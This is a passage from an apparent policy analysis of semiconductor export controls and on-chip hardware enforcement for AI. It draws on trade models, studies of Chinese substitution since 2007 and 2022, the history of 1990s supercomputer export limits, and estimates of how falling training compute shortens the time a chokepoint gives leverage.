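The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman set out the best-known theory of chokepoints in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They argue that global networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs, because newcomers gain most by joining the hubs that others already use. A state with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it or cut others off from it. Hardware enforcement could allow both. The United States has used such leverage before, most extensively in its Cold War export controls. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) draws lessons from those controls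 for controls on China.

Farrell (2026) warns in *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot* that when every state tries to use chokepoints, all of them become less secure. A country that has lost access to a hub, or has seen others lose it, has a reason to build a way around it.

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2024), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, turn this idea into a mathematical model of the world economy. It has four main assumptions:

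- A dominant country, the hegemon, can threaten to suspend trade or finance with foreign firms unless they do what it wants.
- A firm gives in as long as the demand costs it less than losing access would.
- Some industries have economies of scale that no single firm controls, so a supplier improves as more customers use it and the alternatives fall behind.
- Other governments foresee the threats and can reshape their own economies in advance to depend less on the hegemon.

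Under these assumptions, trade makes the hegemon more powerful because it leaves everyone else with poor substitutes. Each government can protect its own country by reducing its dependence, but when all do so, the world economy fragments inefficiently. In the 2026 version of the paper, Clayton and colleagues add that a hegemon can gain by committing to limit its coercion, because other countries then stay in its network and its power lasts longer.

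Clayton and colleagues also find that power rises disproportionately as the hegemon approaches control of the whole supply of an input. A standard formula from trade economics shows why. If a buyer loses suppliers that accounted for a share s of its spending on an input, the cost of that input is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(1 / (σ − 1))

where σ measures how easily one supplier's product can replace another's. The table uses an illustrative value of 5 for σ.

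| Share of the input that the hegemon controls | Rise in the buyer's cost after a cut-off |
|---|---|
| 50% | 19% |
| 75% | 41% |
| 90% | 78% |
| 98.7% | 196% |
| 100% | no limit |

ASML has an estimated 98.7% of the market for immersion DUV machines. By this formula, a competitor that raised its share from 1.3% to 10% would remove more than half of the damage that a cut-off could do. The formula overstates this effect for lithography, because it assumes the remaining suppliers can expand at their current prices, which a new toolmaker can't do for years. It still shows that the first usable substitute removes more leverage than any later one, even if it never wins much of the market.

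A control can also defeat its own purpose by being too strict. Suppose, as a made-up example, that access to foreign chips is worth $100 billion a year to a country, and that making its own would cost $40 billion a year. If a control denies it a fifth of the chips, it loses $20 billion a year and does better to accept the loss. If the control denies it three-fifths, it loses $60 billion a year and does better to make its own chips, which ends the leverage over all $100 billion.

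The example assumes that the country can build a substitute, considers only costs and benefits, and knows how strict the control will remain. If the country instead thinks there is an even chance that the mild control will become a total one, its expected loss is also $60 billion, and it will start building immediately. Restraint therefore preserves leverage only if the target expects it to last. The United States has tightened its limits several times since 2022, which makes any promise of restraint hard to believe.

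Hardware enforcement might shorten a chokepoint's life less than a ban does, because a developer who can buy the best chips with safety checks has less reason to pay for an inferior substitute than one who can't buy them at all. But a government that suspects the checks could be used to spy on it or switch off its chips may see little difference between buying those chips and being banned from buying them.

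Other models give the controlling country better prospects. *The Silicon Sword Hanging Over China's Head* uses a Stackelberg game, in which one side moves first and the other responds. The United States moves first and uses its semiconductor advantages to force China into difficult trade-offs. Theory alone can't establish which result is right, because that depends on how much a substitute costs and how long it takes to build.

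### Who lost sales, and who gained them?

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, studies American suppliers whose Chinese customers the US government put on its trade lists. It compares these suppliers with other American exporters to China of similar size in the same industry, from three years before the listing to three years after.

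The suppliers pulled back further than the law required. They ended 50% to 75% more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on the lists, and formed 60% to 68% fewer new ones with Chinese customers. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that suppliers feared later listings or resale of their goods to a listed firm. The suppliers didn't replace the lost customers at home or in friendly countries during the three years. Their revenue fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6%, relative to the comparison firms. Their share prices fell by 2.5% more than market movements would explain, a total loss of $130 billion across 156 companies.

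The listed Chinese firms adjusted faster. They replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones, so their number of suppliers hardly changed. Foreign companies that already sold to them also gained revenue, especially those in countries allied with the United States.

These results support part of the backfire argument. Chinese suppliers gained customers, and they had more to compete for than the lists alone would have created, because American firms also dropped customers they could still legally serve. However, a count of suppliers doesn't show whether the new ones make equally good products. The study also covers many industries, and a listed telecoms firm can replace an American cable supplier much more easily than a fab can replace a lithography machine.

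Lost sales could also shorten the American lead by leaving American firms with less money for research. The evidence for this is weak so far. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant fall in the suppliers' capital spending, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a CSIS study that found no harm to innovation at thirty firms. CSIS's *Back & Forth 5* includes a reply to Marco Macchiavelli, who co-wrote the New York Fed study. The reply accepts that controls reduce profits but argues that what matters is a firm's position relative to its competitors. On this view, the greater danger is that foreign competitors take the lost sales and help China reach the frontier sooner.

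Foreign competitors filled some of the gap left by American exporters. *The unintended effects of U.S. export controls on the semiconductor supply chain*, by three European Commission researchers (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), examines controls that the United States imposed alone. American chip exports fell significantly, while the European Union, Japan and Singapore exported significantly more chipmaking equipment. *The impact of the US-China chip ban on third parties* (Klement, 2026) puts the fall in American chip exports to China at 22% to 36%. Klement concludes that the controls failed to slow China, whose share of the world semiconductor industry rose by 18% between 2017 and 2023. However, that share includes mature chips, which the controls mostly did not cover, and the figure doesn't show how much the share would have risen without the controls.

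China's purchases from other countries weaken the idea that export controls gave its toolmakers a protected home market. A congressional investigation found that gaps between national controls had let Chinese companies legally buy nearly $40 billion of sophisticated chipmaking tools, according to PYMNTS (2025). Chinese toolmakers often still had to compete with the best Dutch and Japanese machines. Fear of future controls may have driven China's increased effort more than protection from foreign competitors did.

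Closing the gaps would make the controls more effective. Fan, Handley and Limão estimate that coordinated controls reduce the target's imports substantially more than American controls alone (reported in Nordqvist 2026, *Export controls work differently when trading partners act together*). But coordination would also leave more of the home market to the target's own suppliers, so it should increase both L and A.

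### Do controls make the target innovate?

The strongest evidence comes from a rule that the United States introduced in June 2007 to keep useful technology from China's military. The draft rule covered 77 categories of product, but after a review, officials removed 18 and controlled the other 59. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese firms that had imported controlled products before 2007 with firms that had imported only the products removed from the list.

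Firms that imported controlled products cut their purchases of those products from the United States by 89.5% relative to comparison firms. Their worldwide purchases fell by 55.4%, so other foreign suppliers made up only part of the loss. In the years to 2013, the same firms raised research spending by 49.1% and patent applications by 41.3%. They patented more in both the controlled technologies and unrelated fields, which suggests that they were trying to replace the missing inputs and also changing what they made. Private firms accounted for most of the response, though there were too few state-owned firms to give a clear result for that group.

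The study also covered Chinese firms that supplied products of the controlled kinds. Their related patent applications rose by 361%, the study's most relevant result on substitution, but from a very low base. The increase was about 0.07 applications per firm per year, from roughly one application a year for every 50 suppliers to one for every 11.

That result may also be too high because of how the study identified suppliers. Tax records of who sold to whom begin only in 2014, so Liu and colleagues used the 2014 records to reconstruct earlier years' supply network. A firm that developed a substitute after 2007 would be more likely to appear in those records than one that tried and failed.

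The comparison between importers has weaknesses too. Officials chose which products to remove partly by whether China could get them elsewhere, so the controlled products probably already had fewer alternative suppliers. A Chinese programme aimed at militarily useful technology would also have favoured the controlled products, and its effects would look like effects of the American rule. When Liu and colleagues matched each firm with a closely similar one, the increase in patenting remained statistically significant but the increase in research spending did not. Another method, which needed firms with complete records and so used a much smaller sample, gave similar but less certain estimates.

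Other research suggests the same. CEPA's *US-China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis* describes a study of controls between 2007 and 2019 that found the affected Chinese firms produced more high-quality innovations.

This evidence makes it likely that A is above zero, but we can infer much less from it about whether A is larger than L. Patents are a sign of effort, and a firm can patent an improved part without being able to make a competitive machine. The firms that lost their imports also had 3.4% lower sales and 5.7% lower capital. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra innovation led to lasting gains in productivity.

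### Chinese chip firms since 2022

Evidence from the chip industry itself is more recent and harder to interpret. In September 2026 several news reports credited American controls with helping China to remove its technological chokepoints. They drew on a Morgan Stanley count of 229 companies that had listed on Shanghai's Star Market since 2022. According to TechRadar's *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*, the share working on chokepoint technologies rose from under a tenth of new listings in 2022 to about a fifth in 2026. Of the 21 such companies in 2026, 19 were in or close to the semiconductor supply chain.

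The count shows that investors are putting money into substitutes, but it can't show that controls are the reason. It has no comparison group, such as companies in equally favoured industries that are not subject to foreign controls. Chinese regulators also decide which companies may list, so a change in their priorities would produce the same trend. And a company can raise money to replace a foreign tool long before it can make one that a fab would choose.

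Market shares have a similar weakness. The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers to take 50% of China's AI chip market in 2026, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. A domestic share can rise either because domestic output grows or because a government stops imports. If China bought 100 foreign chips and 25 of its own in one year, then 25 of each in the next, the domestic share would rise from 20% to 50% with no increase in the number of Chinese chips.

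CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, the most detailed early assessment of the controls, gives examples of both effects. Written after the October 2023 tightening, it reports that the memory maker YMTC was laying off a tenth of its staff and that SMIC expected delays of up to six months at a $7.6 billion plant because it couldn't get key equipment. It also lists Chinese responses, including $1.8 billion in direct subsidies to 190 listed chipmakers in 2022, stockpiling, and pressure on Chinese customers to replace American chips in their products. It concludes that the ability of the United States and its allies to significantly slow China in microelectronics "is a hypothesis—nothing more".

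Some Chinese companies say that the controls helped them. Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* cites Huawei executives who say American policy played a part in the company's turn to its own technology. The executives know Huawei's plans better than outsiders do, but they have an interest in persuading Washington that its restrictions are pointless. Their statements are better evidence that Huawei's priorities changed than of how much sooner it will succeed.

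### What would China have done without controls?

China's push for self-sufficiency in chips began before the main controls, so the controls can't have caused all of it. The government founded its national chip investment fund, known as the Big Fund, in September 2014, five years before the United States restricted Huawei. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* cites an American industry estimate that China has committed well over $150 billion to semiconductors for 2014 to 2030.

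The growth of mature-node production supports the same conclusion. According to the CSIS account of China's localisation drive, Chinese capacity for these chips grew four times as fast as world demand between 2014 and 2025 and reached about half of the world total. Foreign suppliers were free to sell China most of these chips throughout this period. Controls may still have had some effect, because Chinese buyers have begun to choose local suppliers partly in case new controls interrupt their imports.

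The controls may have changed who took part in China's drive to rely less on American technology. According to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, they aligned Chinese organisations that had been less committed to that goal. This is plausible, because a private company that can buy the best foreign part has little reason to accept a worse Chinese one, regardless of the national plan. It also fits the finding that private firms drove the response to the 2007 rule. Chinese toolmakers need demanding customers who will test their machines and report the faults, and they had trouble finding such customers before the controls.

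Continued sales would also have helped China. The Congressional Research Service notes that open trade before 2018 earned revenue for American firms but also let China develop some competitive capabilities. In 2000 Hu Qili, the minister responsible for the information industry, said that South Korea's chipmakers had grown by cooperating with the United States and Japan, and that China could not succeed by developing in isolation.

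CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* describes a similar case in electric cars, where Tesla's business in China helped local suppliers grow and improve, and they then began supplying Tesla's competitors. Many of Tesla's early Chinese employees now work for those competitors. CSIS does not claim that controls would definitely have stopped China's rise in electric cars or solar power, but the case counts against the idea that selling to China keeps it dependent. Emily Harding of CSIS made a similar point about chips in November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny* (2026), she said that some policymakers felt misled by the argument that sales would hold back China's own industry.

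China's record in chips only partly supports either side. Its best fabs caught up fastest between 1994 and 2002, when they could buy almost any tool, so they clearly learned a great deal from open trade. Yet SMIC was two generations behind in both 2014 and 2019, although it could still buy nearly everything except EUV machines. Without export controls, China would probably have better chips today but weaker toolmakers.

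### A comparison that would separate the two

A convincing test would compare types of chipmaking tools that China's planners had favoured equally and that were about equally hard to make, but that came under foreign controls at different times. It should measure performance in real production, such as the number of wafers a Chinese machine processes per hour and its yield. If controls were the main cause of progress, each type of tool should improve faster after its own control date, whereas all types should improve together if the main cause were the national drive.

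Because the American, Japanese and Dutch controls began on different dates, their effect can be partly separated from that of China's national drive to make its own tools. Chinese suppliers' shares of the market for each type of tool are known, but they are a poor measure of performance, especially now that fabs have to buy half of the equipment for new capacity domestically. Fabs may also have acted before the controls began. The Dutch controls on measurement and inspection tools took effect in April 2025, but a fab that expected them would have started looking for Chinese tools earlier, which would make an effect of the controls look like part of the national drive.

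A second comparison, between two chipmakers, could help measure L. YMTC has been on the US Entity List since December 2022, whereas CXMT, another Chinese memory maker, was still not on it in September 2025 and could buy some tools that YMTC could not. If YMTC adopted Chinese tools sooner but its yields or expansion suffered, comparing it with CXMT would give a rough idea of both effects. With only two companies, which make different kinds of memory, this would be a case study rather than proof.

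### When is delay worth the price?

Supporters of export controls can accept that controls speed up substitution and still think them worthwhile, because an unused advantage may last longer but imposes no conditions on anyone. The think tank FDD (2025) argues that controls needn't be perfect to raise China's costs, slow its AI development and give the United States time to strengthen its supply chains.

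Suppose a chokepoint would last 15 years if its holder sold freely and 12 if the holder restricted sales. Someone who needs the target to stay behind for the next five years loses nothing by restricting sales, because the three lost years come after that. But for someone who wants to begin hardware enforcement in year eight, the restriction shortens the useful period from seven years to four.

The choice therefore depends on when the most dangerous AI systems are likely to appear. The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* contrasts two views. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that extremely powerful AI could arrive by 2026 or 2027, while the technology analyst Ben Thompson doubts that controls will work if such AI takes a decade or more to arrive. China would have time to develop its own manufacturing in a decade, but not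 by 2027.

In Rhodium Group's account of the current dispute, supporters of tight controls believe that AI systems able to build their own successors may be only months away and would give the leading country a decisive advantage. They also argue that the United States can risk slowing its own development for safety's sake only if China slows down too. Critics such as Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, expect more gradual progress and want to keep China dependent on American chips. Rhodium thinks a mixed policy is most likely, and that Beijing would continue to pursue self-reliance under it.

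Delay is also worth more if the country that gains the time uses it well. In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) argues that controls can hold China back for a while but can't secure lasting American leadership. The paper recommends that the United States combine narrow restrictions with sustained investment in domestic innovation. For AI safety, the equivalent would be designing and testing the on-chip checks while the chokepoint lasts.

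## What happens to a control fixed at one level of performance?

A control fixed at one level of performance fails once machines of that level are too common to track, even if no other country has learned to make them. The United States learned this when it limited exports of high-performance computers by speed. It raised the limit almost a thousandfold between 1991 and 2002. The controls could still slow other countries down, but they could not stop them for long from getting computers of any particular speed or doing the weapons work that needed it.

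Hardware enforcement for AI would face the same difficulty, because it would usually aim to prevent a dangerous computation, not just to preserve a lead. The difficulty is worse for AI because the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of at least three each year, by current estimates.

### Two bounds on a workable limit

Early supercomputers were easy to control because they were large, few in number and dependent on the manufacturer's support, which made it hard to buy or use one in secret (Johnston 1998, *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*). In 1984 the United States and Japan, the main producers, agreed to coordinate their exports. Buyers in many countries had to accept safeguards such as round-the-clock surveillance, limits on who could use the machine, and software to audit what it had run. Hardware enforcement would rely on similar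 leverage over buyers.

This arrangement weakened in the early 1990s, when makers of ordinary workstations began to combine several microprocessors in one machine. In 1995 the US Departments of Commerce and Defense sponsored a Stanford University study of whether any limit would still work. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, argued that the controls made sense only under three conditions:

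- Some problems of great importance to national security can't be solved well without high-performance computers.
- Some countries of concern have the scientific and military ability to work on those problems.
- High-performance computers have features that let governments control them.

From these conditions they derived two bounds. The lower bound of controllability is the performance below which computers are too widely available for export controls to work. The upper bound is the performance that the least demanding of the feared uses requires, leaving out uses that common machines can already handle. A limit T is useful only if

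L ≤ T ≤ D

where L is the lower bound and D is what the feared use requires. If T is below L, officials and companies waste effort on machines they can't keep track of. If T is above D, the rule lets through machines that can do the feared work. Once L rises above D, no limit can deny that use.

Goodman and colleagues took L to be the performance of the best machines already in use in countries of concern or of the best Western machines that suppliers could not track, whichever was higher. By 1995 the Western figure was higher. Their examples of Western machines that were hard to track were the Cray CS6400 and the Silicon Graphics Challenge. A customer could buy a small version for a few hundred thousand dollars or less, often through a dealer, and add processor boards later without telling the manufacturer. Silicon Graphics had sold several thousand of its machines. Companies' estimates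 of how many machines they could sell before tracking became difficult ranged from about 200 to several thousand.

A new model took about two years to become uncontrollable, because enough machines had to be sold and a second-hand market had to develop. This delay made the lower bound fairly easy to forecast, since the machines that would be uncontrollable in 1997 were already coming onto the market in 1995. Goodman and colleagues put the lower bound at 4,000–5,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) in mid-1995 and expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

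The study estimated the upper bound by asking people who did military computing for the smallest machine they could manage with. One group of uses, mostly in weapons research, needed at least about 7,000 MTOPS. Another, which included battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles, needed at least about 10,000. A workable limit therefore existed in 1995, but only just. The study forecast that common machines would be able to handle the least demanding of the research uses by 1997. If the lower bound grew steadily between the forecasts, it would reach 10,000 in about 1998.

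Goodman and colleagues noted that the computing needed for a problem of fixed size also falls as software and algorithms improve. They found that many important uses had never needed the fastest machines. According to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), American engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray rated at 958 MTOPS. That was about a fifth of the level Goodman and colleagues considered uncontrollable in 1995. A country with such a computer would still have needed the factories and skills to build the aircraft, so computing was not always the best thing to control.

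### From 195 to 190,000 MTOPS

The table shows the limits above which American companies needed a licence or special safeguards to export a computer. From 1995, the figures are for civilian buyers in countries such as China, Russia and India. Military buyers there faced lower limits until 2000. Most of the changes took effect some months after the announcement.

| Announced | Limit in MTOPS | Main reason |
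|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | The United States and Japan replaced a list of named machines with a performance limit |
| Late 1993 | 1,500 | Ordinary workstations had begun to exceed the old limit |
| October 1995 | 7,000 | The Stanford study forecast that machines of about this speed would be uncontrollable by 1997 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Officials judged that faster machines had become widely available |
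| February 2000 | 20,000 | Same argument |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Same argument |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | President Clinton wanted to end the controls, for lack of a meaningful standard |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Officials expected servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors to be common |

On average, the limit doubled about every 13 months. Commercial pressure was important from the start. Johnston describes heavy lobbying by computer makers before the 1993 change. The Clinton administration said the change would let them compete freely in a $35 billion market. It had wanted a limit of 2,000 MTOPS but settled for 1,500 after Japan objected.

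The October 1995 decision followed the Stanford forecast closely, but it relied on exporters to distinguish civilian from military customers. Exports to military buyers in China and Russia needed a licence above 2,000 MTOPS, while exports to civilian buyers needed one only above 7,000. The distinction was hard to make in China, where many state-owned companies had ties to the armed forces. American firms exported 77 high-performance computers to China between January 1996 and September 1997, all without individual licences.

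Some computers reached places the controls were meant to keep them out of. Russia obtained 16 IBM computers for the laboratory where the Soviet Union had designed its hydrogen bomb, and a Sun computer turned up at a Chinese military research institute in Changsha. After American pressure, Russia moved its machines to a commercial centre and the Changsha computer was returned to the United States. Congress responded in 1997 by requiring exporters to give notice of sales of computers above 2,000 MTOPS to these countries, and officials to check the machines after delivery. By January 2002 about 700 checks were overdue, though some were for computers that had since become too slow to be worth controlling.

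*High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, a 1998 follow-up to the Stanford study, concluded that controls were still viable but much weaker than before. Many military uses needed fast computers, but it was increasingly hard to find one that was extremely important, within the abilities of a country of concern, and dependent on a machine that governments could still control.

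Ordinary computers caught up a few years later. McLoughlin and Fergusson put most new desktop computers in 2004 at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS. A shopper could therefore buy a home computer that would have needed an export licence for China in 1996.

### Were the machines really beyond control?

GAO, the congressional audit agency, thought the government had given up too easily. The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999) records its main objections, made at a hearing in September 1998. GAO said the Stanford study lacked the evidence to show that the machines were uncontrollable. The study also had not assessed what countries such as China and India could do with them, although its sponsors had asked for this. The study's lead author replied that the government's own data were too poor for such an assessment.

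GAO also found that American companies dominated the market, that three Japanese firms were their only global competitors, and that China and Russia could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS elsewhere without restrictions.

William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, accepted these findings but thought GAO should instead have asked whether a country could get the components. Chips had been almost free of controls since 1989, and anyone with enough skill could combine many of them into a fast computer. He predicted that if American firms had to leave a market, Korean, Taiwanese and European rivals would be competing for its most advanced customers within 9 to 12 months.

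India's experience supports Reinsch's point about ingredients. In 1986 its weather bureau installed a Cray under safeguards that kept other Indian scientists from using it. Frustrated by the cost and the restrictions, Indian institutes built their own machines from processors they could buy freely, and in 1992 introduced one with 64 processors. Goodman and colleagues found that nearly all the microprocessors used for this kind of work came from American companies or from foreign firms licensed to make American designs. The United States still had a chokepoint in chips, but had stopped using it because the same chips went into huge numbers of ordinary computers.

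GAO's criticism grew stronger with each increase in the limit. In 2000, GAO reported that it could not assess the latest change because officials had based it on two terms, "widely available" and "uncontrollable", that neither law nor regulation defined. In 2002, GAO checked the claim that ten named companies would soon be selling 32-processor Itanium servers and found that only Unisys was making one. Some of the others planned to start in 2003 or later, and some had no plans to. Defense officials told GAO that they based the new limit on the market and on what they believed they could control, not on what the machines could do for a foreign military. Computers at or below the new limit could meet 98% of the US Defense Department's own needs.

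On this evidence, the 1995 decision was better founded than the one in 2002. In 1995, machines close to the new limit were already on the market and selling by the thousand. In 2002, officials relied on an industry forecast that turned out to be wrong, and two years later the new limit was still about 16 times the speed of the fastest ordinary desktops. The State Department defended the 2002 limit by arguing that countries could link smaller computers into clusters, and the combined rating of sixteen such desktops would match the limit. But the Defense Department had concluded in October 2001 that a cluster was not as capable as a single machine with the same rating.

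### A new measure of speed

The disagreement over clusters exposed a weakness in MTOPS, which measured the theoretical speed of a machine's processors. Many scientific problems require processors to exchange data constantly, and slow links between them leave much of that speed unused. Goodman and colleagues had found that clusters did well on work that divided into independent pieces, such as image analysis, but poorly on problems such as weather prediction. They therefore left clusters out of the lower bound, although they considered most clusters uncontrollable.

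GAO, a Defense Department advisory board and the think tank CSIS all called for an end to MTOPS in 2000 and 2001. In December 2005 the countries that coordinate such controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed on a replacement called adjusted peak performance, which the United States adopted in 2006. The new measure counts additions and multiplications on numbers at least 64 bits long, weights them by type of processor, and expresses the result in trillions of operations per second. A rule that BIS, the Commerce Department's export control agency, issued in early 2023 still refers to it.

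The new measure could sort computers more accurately, but it could not solve the underlying problem. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that critics objected to replacing one measure of relative speed with another while technology kept advancing. Any such measure also reflects the kind of computing its designers had in mind. AI training mostly uses numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so a chip can be excellent for training but rate much lower on a measure based on 64-bit calculations.

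### Keeping a rival behind, or denying a capability

A control meant to keep a rival behind can move with the leading edge, as the American practice of keeping Chinese chipmaking two generations back did. When a new generation arrives, officials can allow exports of an older one and still keep the rival behind. The limit is then a fixed fraction of the best available performance and can rise indefinitely.

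A control meant to deny a dangerous capability fails if its threshold rises above the level at which the danger begins. In 1998 the US Department of Energy concluded that India and Pakistan, which had just tested nuclear weapons, might be able to make better use of computers of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS in their weapons programmes. A later study from the department found that machines with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to China's weapons designers. By 2002 a civilian buyer in any of these countries could import a 190,000 MTOPS machine without a licence. The controls remained in place, but they no longer denied these countries the computing that the department had judged useful for weapons work.

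Much of the dispute between GAO and the Commerce Department came from this difference in aims. GAO wanted officials to decide first which military uses to prevent and then look for ways to control the machines. Reinsch said the administration had worked in the opposite order. He told the senators that engineers could design nuclear weapons on an office PC, so a study showing that some exports did harm would not help if nobody could stop those exports. In his view, the government could still stay ahead. Staying ahead is a reasonable policy for a country competing with another, but it offers little protection against a weapon that is dangerous even in the hands of someone far behind.

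Denial can be partial. Goodman and colleagues expected new military uses to keep appearing at higher levels of performance, so a rising limit could stop restricting old uses and still restrict new ones. A rising limit might also work for AI if each generation of systems brought a new and worse danger that needed more computing. This helps only if the world can live with the dangers that the limit no longer restricts.

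Controls that move with the leading edge can also fail. They work only if the best machines perform much better than common ones, and Goodman and colleagues warned that this gap would narrow if manufacturers built their best computers from parts anyone could buy. This had already begun in 1995, when the fastest parallel computers used processors designed for workstations. Today's largest AI systems also consist of thousands of similar chips, but few companies can make those chips and governments still restrict their sale.

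The computer controls failed largely because American companies sold so many machines, and a sale usually ended the seller's influence over how the buyer used the machine. Under hardware enforcement, selling more chips would not weaken the rule if every chip carried a working safety check. The lower bound would then depend on chips without checks, including those made by a country outside the agreement, so how soon such a country can make enough of them is crucial.

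### When leverage over a level ends

A simple model gives the date:

end of leverage = leader's start date + lag + years to reach sufficient volume

The start date is the year the leader began volume production of chips good enough for the feared computation. The lag is the time until a follower outside the agreement can make them too. The last term is the time the follower then needs to make enough of them for the computation.

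TSMC began volume production of 7 nm chips in 2018, and SMIC followed five years later. If SMIC then needed two years to make enough chips, leverage over this level ended in 2025, seven years after it began. This is shorter than the decay argument's one to two decades because leverage in the model ends when one unwilling follower can make enough chips, which happens before the node has enough makers to become a commodity. The longer period is more relevant to a criminal group, which can't build a fab and must wait until someone will sell to it.

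The volume term depends on the size of the computation. As an illustration, consider a training run of 10²⁶ operations on Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm AI chip that can perform up to 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Chips in large clusters spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40% of that speed over a run of 100 days. Then:

operations per chip = 312 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 1.08 × 10²¹

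chips needed = 10²⁶ ÷ (1.08 × 10²¹) ≈ 93,000

In computing power, 93,000 A100s equal roughly 30,000 of the later H100s. The Institute for Progress estimate quoted earlier puts Chinese production at 1.7 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2026. Even if that is ten times too high, China would have enough chips of its own for the run, so withholding foreign chips could delay a Chinese programme of this size but probably not prevent it. Almost any smaller country or private group would still find it very hard to obtain 93,000 restricted chips.

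### The computing needed also falls

So far the model has treated the size of the feared computation as fixed, but researchers keep finding better algorithms, data and training methods that let them train an equally capable AI system with fewer operations. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

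The next table applies this range to the illustrative run and adds a rate of 10 as a middle case. It shows how many A100s would be needed to reach the same capability in 100 days.

| Years from now | Threefold a year | Tenfold a year | Sixtyfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93,000 | 93,000 | 93,000 |
| 1 | 31,000 | 9,300 | 1,500 |
| 2 | 10,300 | 930 | 26 |
| 3 | 3,400 | 93 | fewer than 1 |
| 5 | 380 | about 1 | fewer than 1 |

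Even at the slowest rate, a project that needs 93,000 chips at the start would need only about 380 five years later. At 400 watts each, the chips' power use would fall from 37 megawatts, which requires a large data centre, to about 150 kilowatts, which an ordinary commercial building could supply. An inspector would have much more trouble finding the smaller project.

The right-hand column is more a warning about the estimates than a forecast. Over five years, a threefold annual gain compounds to a factor of 243, and a sixtyfold gain to almost 800 million. The fastest rate is unlikely to last, because a capable model must still fit in a chip's memory and learn from a large amount of data. Some improvements may also help large training runs more than small ones, in which case a small project would save less computing power than these rates imply. But a government choosing a limit today can't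 tell whether it will need to lower that limit by a factor of hundreds or of many thousands by 2031.

As algorithms improve and training needs less computation, older chips become useful again. Suppose a chip made at 28 nm, already a commodity node, does one-fiftieth of the work of an A100. The original run would need more than 4.6 million of them. After five years of threefold annual gains in algorithmic efficiency, it would need about 19,000. At that rate, three and a half years of better algorithms would make up for the difference between the two chips. Leverage over a capability could therefore end even if 7 nm chips never became a commodity, so the slow spread of the newest nodes is much less reassuring.

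The follower's own supply of chips is usually growing at the same time. If the follower has 1/R of the computing it needs, increases its supply by a factor s each year, and the need falls by a factor g each year, it reaches the required level after

t = ln R ÷ ln (s × g)

years. The table takes a follower with a thousandth of what it needs that doubles its supply every year.

| Annual fall in the computing needed | Years until the follower has enough |
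|---|---|
| None | 10.0 |
| Threefold | 3.9 |
| Tenfold | 2.3 |
| Sixtyfold | 1.4 |

In Goodman and colleagues' terms, L rises while D falls. Their forecast for the 1990s implied that L would grow by only about a third each year, and they described D as drifting downward. For AI, the estimates Barnett cites suggest that D falls faster than L rose then. The gap between L and D would therefore close sooner, even if a government reviewed its limit every year, as Goodman and colleagues recommended.

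Barnett considers a system in which governments ban training runs above a certain size and keep all large clusters of AI chips in monitored data centres. As efficiency improves, they would have to lower the permitted size and monitor smaller and smaller clusters. Barnett thinks the approach would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Long before that, developers might learn to spread one training run across many small clusters, each within the rules. As with the clustering problem of the 1990s, this depends on how well the work can be done over slow connections.

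The computing needed can also drop suddenly if someone steals or publishes a dangerous model, because others can then use it without repeating the training. A model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a cluster of only a few, according to Barnett, and the largest openly available models take up only about a terabyte. A rule that only limits the size of training runs doesn't stop people from using such a model, and the relevant D becomes the computing needed to run it.

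### Do the leaders gain as much?

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown argue that better algorithms give more people access to a given capability, but also let the companies with the most chips get better results from the computing they already have. Those companies will therefore probably discover dangerous capabilities first, and can use the time before others catch up to warn governments and prepare defences.

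For a control meant to keep a rival behind, this is a strong reply. If both sides have the same algorithms and one has 1,000 times as much computing, a threefold improvement leaves it with 1,000 times as much. It does less for a control meant to deny a capability, since the follower still reaches the dangerous level, only later than the leader. How much later depends on the rate of improvement. With both sides' hardware held constant, the follower arrives

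ln 1,000 ÷ ln g

years after the leader. That is 6.3 years if efficiency improves threefold a year but only 1.7 years if it improves sixtyfold. The leader's advantage in computing is the same in both cases, but in the second it has much less time to prepare.

Whether that time is useful depends on the danger. Software companies can fix many of the flaws in their programs within months of an AI system finding them, if they hear about them first. Developing and distributing a vaccine against an engineered virus could take longer than the 1.7 years, and the leader's better models would help only with the parts that computing can speed up.

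## Would safety hardware arrive, and stay in force, before the leverage runs out?

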